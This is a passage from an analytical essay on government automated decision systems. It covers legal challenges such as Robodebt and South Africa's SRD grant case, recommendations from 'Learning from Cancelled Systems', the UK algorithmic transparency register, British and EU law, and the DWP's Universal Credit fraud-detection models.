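Redden and colleagues found ten legal challenges. Eight succeeded, one was still pending, and in one the government withdrew the system before the hearing. The legal grounds varied. Teachers in Houston won because a secret formula for rating their work denied them due process, a French court found that facial recognition in schools broke European data protection law, and Poland's system for scoring unemployed people violated the constitutional right to privacy.

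These results are a poor guide to a new claimant's chances, because a system that survived a failed lawsuit would not be on a list of cancellations. At least one of the successful lawsuits also did not cause the cancellation, since Indiana had already cancelled its contract with IBM when the two sued each other.

Even a strong case can take years to reach a judgment, and a government can avoid a ruling by settling with the person who sued. In Australia, Madeleine Masterton sued over Robodebt before Amato did, and Centrelink wiped her debt. The legal scholar Rashida Richardson, whom Redden and colleagues quote, says litigation is costly and slow and may not reach the companies that supply the software. Lawsuits did win refunds and compensation for Robodebt's victims, which press coverage and protest could not have done on their own.

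South Africa's courts are now dealing with a larger case. In May 2020 the country introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, now worth R370 (about US$23) a month, for people with almost no income. allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026) describes how regulations of April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases treated an automated verdict as final. Appeals were also online. The system checks government databases and applicants' bank accounts for signs of other income, and can mistake a loan or a gift from a relative for earnings.

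The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Automated vetting cannot account for all of that fall, because the government also tightened the income limit in 2022.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, began the case in July 2023, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants joined it. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. Judge Leonard Twala found that the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people*). He also ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise both the grant and the income limit over time (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

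The government appealed, which normally suspends an order under South African law. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the applicants argued that the databases wrongly excluded people in 33 per cent of cases and that the government rejected 99 per cent of appeals (Roberts 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*).

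The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November 2026, more than three years after the case began. About 8 million people receive the grant, out of a target group the government once estimated at 18.3 million. The social development department hopes to send Cabinet a plan for permanent income support by the end of March 2027, but says it will have to revise the plan if the court rules against the regulations.

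## The ten recommendations and what governments have done since

Most of these lawsuits came after people had lost money or care. Redden and colleagues addressed their ten recommendations to national and local government in the United Kingdom. Nearly all the recommendations concern what an agency should do before it starts using a system.

| Recommendation | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Public registers | All levels of government list their automated systems and keep the list current |
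| Resources for regulators | Oversight bodies get the means to investigate these systems |
| Impact assessments | Agencies study effects on equality before launch, including how the system will address systemic injustice |
| Legal review | Agencies publish their reasons for thinking a system lawful |
| Procurement support | Agencies check whether they have the expertise to question suppliers, and get more if they need it |
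| Burden of proof | Whoever introduces a system shows that it is safe and effective |
| Account of history | Agencies explain in public how they will avoid the failures of earlier systems |
| Public engagement | Agencies involve the public and civil society in decisions about systems that affect them |
| "No go" areas | Agencies find out where the public does not want automation |
| Politics of care | Agencies take time to consult, respond to criticism and remain free to refuse a system |

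"Learning from Cancelled Systems" also calls on agencies to stop using automation to charge people or infer guilt, though its final list omits this demand. The state would have to prove its claim, and the accused person would get information about the case and resources to challenge it. This would have done more than any of the ten recommendations to prevent Robodebt, because Centrelink often had no evidence of a debt except an annual average. It would also have stopped MiDAS from treating an unanswered notice as proof of fraud.

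### Registers and regulators

A register addresses secrecy. Advocates want each entry to give a system's purpose, the data and variables it uses, and the results of any audits. Families in Hackney could have learned from such an entry that the council was scoring them, and objected sooner. A register would not have stopped Robodebt, which the Australian government defended for years after the public knew about it.

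Better-funded regulators could look for harmful systems themselves. Canada's privacy commissioners opened their Clearview investigation only after press reports. Regulators also need the power to make decisions that bind agencies. Australia's tribunal ruled against income averaging, but Centrelink kept using it for everyone who had not appealed.

Britain now has a national register built on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for describing algorithmic tools. The government launched the standard in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, also covers agencies and other arm's-length bodies that deal with the public. Departments and these bodies must publish a record for any tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences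 decisions with a public effect.

Few bodies published records at first. By April 2026 the register held 125 records, all but nine added since the start of 2025, as Trendall reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026). Departments had a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025, and they met it, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The target did not cover the public bodies attached to departments. The live register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, includes a mortgage calculator, many chatbots and a tool that predicts how businesses will respond to attempts to recover tax debts.

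The largest gap is in local services. According to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is only a recommendation for the wider public sector. Police forces do not have to take part either. When someone asked for all police submissions, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* listed two. The mandatory rule still does not cover the bodies responsible for the three British cases that Redden and colleagues studied in depth: Hackney's family scores, the councils' risk-based verification of benefit claims, and a risk assessment tool that Durham police used from 2016 to 2020. In *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the Government Digital Service planned to extend the standard to more of the public sector, starting with the remaining arm's-length bodies.

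Government policy, not statute, requires central departments to publish. They may also withhold details for the same reasons that freedom of information law allows, but under that law a requester can complain and have the decision reviewed. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that departments therefore risked "marking their own homework".

The government's guidance on digital spending now requires departments to comply with the standard, as PublicTechnology reported in *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025). This gives the standard some force and is a useful way to influence procurement, but it doesn't test whether a product works.

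### Checks before launch

Five of the recommendations concern what an agency should establish before it starts using a system. Perhaps the most practical one is about procurement. Redden and colleagues suggest that public bodies ask whether anyone in their senior leadership has the technical knowledge to question a supplier. Someone with that knowledge might have noticed that Indiana's contract with IBM rewarded quick refusals, or that the American health records software bought for HealthSMART did not suit hospitals in Victoria.

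Legal review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Robodebt had a legal review, and officials went ahead against their lawyers' advice. Publication is therefore the valuable part of the recommendation, since claimants' lawyers could have used that advice years earlier. An internal reviewer might well have cleared SyRI because legislation authorized it, and it took a court to find that the legislation itself violated the right to privacy.

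Redden and colleagues point out that agencies normally assess the impact of one system at a time, although someone who claims benefits, rents from the council and has a child known to social services may face several. Most official impact assessment templates overlook this. Suppose five systems each wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest people, and their errors are unrelated. An honest person subject to all five has a 77 per cent chance of never being flagged (0.95 to the power of five). Almost one in four such people will be wrongly flagged at least once, although each agency can report an error rate of only 5 per cent. Agencies cannot make this calculation unless they know about one another's systems, which is another reason for a register.

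"Learning from Cancelled Systems" also recommends that assessments explain how a system will address systemic injustice. This is a demanding requirement for simple tools such as letter-sorting software, and the report does not say what would count as enough. A narrower test of whether the system will make existing inequalities worse would be easier to apply and would still have raised doubts about SyRI's use in poor neighbourhoods.

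On proof of effectiveness, "Learning from Cancelled Systems" compares automated systems with other products subject to health and safety rules. It says a supplier should test a tool against criteria set in advance. It cites What Works for Children's Social Care, a British research centre that built and tested predictive models for children's services and found no evidence that they worked well. The centre concluded that anyone promoting such models should have to show that they work. Los Angeles County's test of AURA on old records met much of this standard.

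Tests on old records cannot answer every question, though, and here the recommendations conflict. Redden and colleagues welcome New Zealand's refusal to test its model on newborns, but the test would have produced the kind of evidence they demand. Baden-Württemberg found a better compromise by running PRECOBS as a trial with outside evaluators, though sending a police patrol to the wrong street does much less harm than failing to help a child at risk.

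The advice to account for history would have been timely in Australia when Robodebt began in 2015. Michigan's MiDAS had already matched records by computer and left people to disprove the result, and the state stopped the system's automated accusations in September of that year. Australian officials probably would not have listened, however, since they ignored their own lawyers.

### New laws in Britain and the European Union

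Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. British law had previously barred organisations from making significant decisions about people by automation alone, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and legal authorisation. The Act allows such decisions much more widely, but keeps tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about these decisions, let them comment on and contest them, and provide human intervention if they ask.

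The Act, which Trendall describes as strengthening citizens' rights, spells out safeguards but removes a general prohibition. It mostly helps people after a decision. Robodebt's victims could already appeal, but few did so successfully. The safeguards apply only when no human has been meaningfully involved. A model that picks out claims for an official to examine can therefore fall outside them, even if it determines who comes under suspicion.

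The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to what Redden and colleagues wanted. It treats many systems used in welfare, policing, education and migration as high-risk. Before using one, a public body must assess who could be harmed and set out how staff will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must also register its use of the system in an EU database, although entries on policing and migration go into a section closed to the public. Suppliers have to document and test their products.

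Since February 2025, the Act has banned using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, and some forms of social scoring. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest. Under the original text, public bodies have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

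Even in full force, the Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule. The British Act applies to automated decisions however simple the software is.

### The DWP's machine learning

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is a good test of whether a government learns from its own record. Since 2021 it has used a machine learning model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans for people waiting for their first payment. The National Audit Office had reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth £98 million to £147 million, in the first 18 months of online applications. According to the DWP's register entry, the model assesses the risk of each request before payment. The riskiest go to an official, who approves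 or rejects them.

The DWP told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. That is under £1.7 million a year, and the department did not tell Trendall's publication whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model. Fraud in advances fell to an estimated £0 to £60 million in 2024–25, but in the letter the department credited most of the improvement to its other controls. The department says the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk, but did not say in that reply what it was being compared with.

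DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found "minimal concerns of discrimination" and concluded that the model was reasonable and proportionate. But it also found that the model was more likely to refer applicants aged 35 and over, even though those referrals were less likely to be correct. The model also referred foreign nationals more often than British nationals, although officials rejected the same share of referred requests from both groups.

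A model's referrals can be equally accurate for two groups and still subject more honest people in one group to extra checks. Suppose the model refers 50 of 1,000 British applicants and 100 of 1,000 foreign applicants, and officials correctly reject a fifth of the referrals from each group. The extra check then falls on 40 honest British applicants and 80 honest foreign ones. Some people would accept that difference if fraud is more common in one group, while others would object that nobody should face more suspicion because of what other people of their nationality have done. Rejections are also an imperfect measure of fraud, because the officials making them know that the model has flagged the request.

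The DWP could fully measure the effect only for age, because it lacks data on other protected characteristics. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had already concluded that the DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine ..." (Public Law Project, *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*). The department promised to retrain the model, and in July 2026 it wrote to the committee about an effectiveness assessment (DWP, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*). This was some five years after launch, whereas Redden and colleagues would have wanted such an assessment beforehand.

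The DWP's most senior official argued that publishing too much information could help fraudsters, according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. The department's register entry redacts 17 fields. A list of the exact signals that trigger a referral would help a fraudster, but the DWP could publish error rates by age or nationality without that risk, and an independent auditor could examine in confidence anything too sensitive to publish.

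In November 2026 the DWP was testing a model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether people receive the correct amount, and can uncover underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud. The DWP says staff will make all decisions. Researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants, and critics worry about secrecy and stress.

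In October, Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023 and what happened to them, broken down by protected characteristic. The answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gave no such figures, but said that the department does not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is consistent with how both models work, since one sends requests to an official and the other selects claims for review, but it did not address Spencer's main concern. The same reply listed more reviews among the measures meant to save £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31.

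The trial still differs from Robodebt in the most important respect, because a flag leads to a check by staff rather than a debt. By January 2024 the department had also stopped automatically suspending payments to accounts that its software flagged as suspicious. An official told MPs that this change followed complaints from claimants and politicians (Big Issue). To follow the advice of Redden and colleagues, the department would have to publish what it learned from the advances model, and how the new model avoids the same disparities, before extending the trial. It could also review a random sample of claims alongside those the model selects. Without a random sample, the department cannot tell how much error the model misses, or whether the model finds error more often than random selection would.

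In 2021 the Australian government dropped a plan to use standardised assessments to set support in its National Disability Insurance Scheme, after critics had nicknamed it "robo-planning". In September 2025 the agency running the scheme chose a new standardised assessment, called I-CAN, to help set people's budgets. The government argued that I-CAN would make decisions more consistent and spare people the cost of specialists' reports. Disability advocates feared that a formula would miss complicated needs and leave staff too little room to correct a bad result. Both sides could be right, and Arkansas's RUGS system did leave staff too little room to correct bad results.

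### Compared with what?

People make mistakes too, and a tool with a high error rate may still be better than the officials it assists. Redden and colleagues accept that human assessment has "its own bias or issues", but reply that a person can discuss a case and explain a decision. They call for more work on how people and software can best operate together.

This reply is only partly convincing. Los Angeles social workers left a boy at home despite four high-risk ratings, and talking to an official doesn't reassure someone the official distrusts. A fair comparison covers the whole process with and without the tool, including how many people each version harms and how easily they can get mistakes corrected. Automation did badly by that measure in Robodebt, because the software sent out far more notices than staff had and left claimants to disprove them. Before buying a tool, agencies seldom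 measure how well their staff make decisions, so they often can't make this comparison.

Checks also cost money and take time, and they can hold up useful tools. Redden and colleagues answer that failure costs more, and Robodebt's cost alone would pay for many assessments. They also say they want to strengthen the public sector's capacity to innovate, not discourage it. But their evidence comes from cancelled systems, so it can't show how many good projects the same rules would delay or block. Their definition of an automated decision system is broad, and their recommendations don't clearly distinguish a benefits model from a mortgage calculator, except that they reserve public engagement for systems that materially affect people. The EU answers this objection better by reserving the heaviest duties for high-risk uses.

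### The right to refuse

Consultation can save a good plan as well as stop a bad one. Boston's school officials used an algorithm to plan bus routes so that pick-up times would be fairer across the city. The American Civil Liberties Union called the effort admirable, but officials had not consulted parents, who learned of the new timetable when it was about to disrupt their lives. After protests, the city dropped the plan and began working out new schedules with parents. Consulting them earlier might have saved the plan. Consultation would have helped less in Indiana, where the problems were the contract and the handling of claims.

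Redden and colleagues say engagement must include the possibility of saying no. Their "politics of care" means that an agency remembers how little its data reveal about a person, takes the time to consult those affected, and is willing to change or abandon its plans in response. This is a vague rule for officials, and an agency could claim to follow it without changing anything, but the option to refuse makes it somewhat more concrete.

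Some campaigners go further and want to ban certain technologies. Foxglove, a British legal campaign group, describes facial recognition as so "intrinsically prone to harmful outcomes" that regulation cannot make it safe. On this view, better accuracy would not solve the problem, because a system that recognises everyone correctly is also a more powerful means of surveillance. Supporters of regulated use reply that a ban gives up benefits such as finding a violent suspect, and New Orleans changed its position for that reason.

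Redden and colleagues leave the choice of "no go" areas largely to public engagement, which is risky for unpopular groups. Most people will never receive a wrongful fraud notice, so a majority might approve a harsh system aimed at benefit claimants. The Dutch court ruled on SyRI without asking whether it was popular. Public consultation can add to the list of forbidden uses, but some limits, including the rule that the state must prove a debt, should hold even when most voters would give them up.
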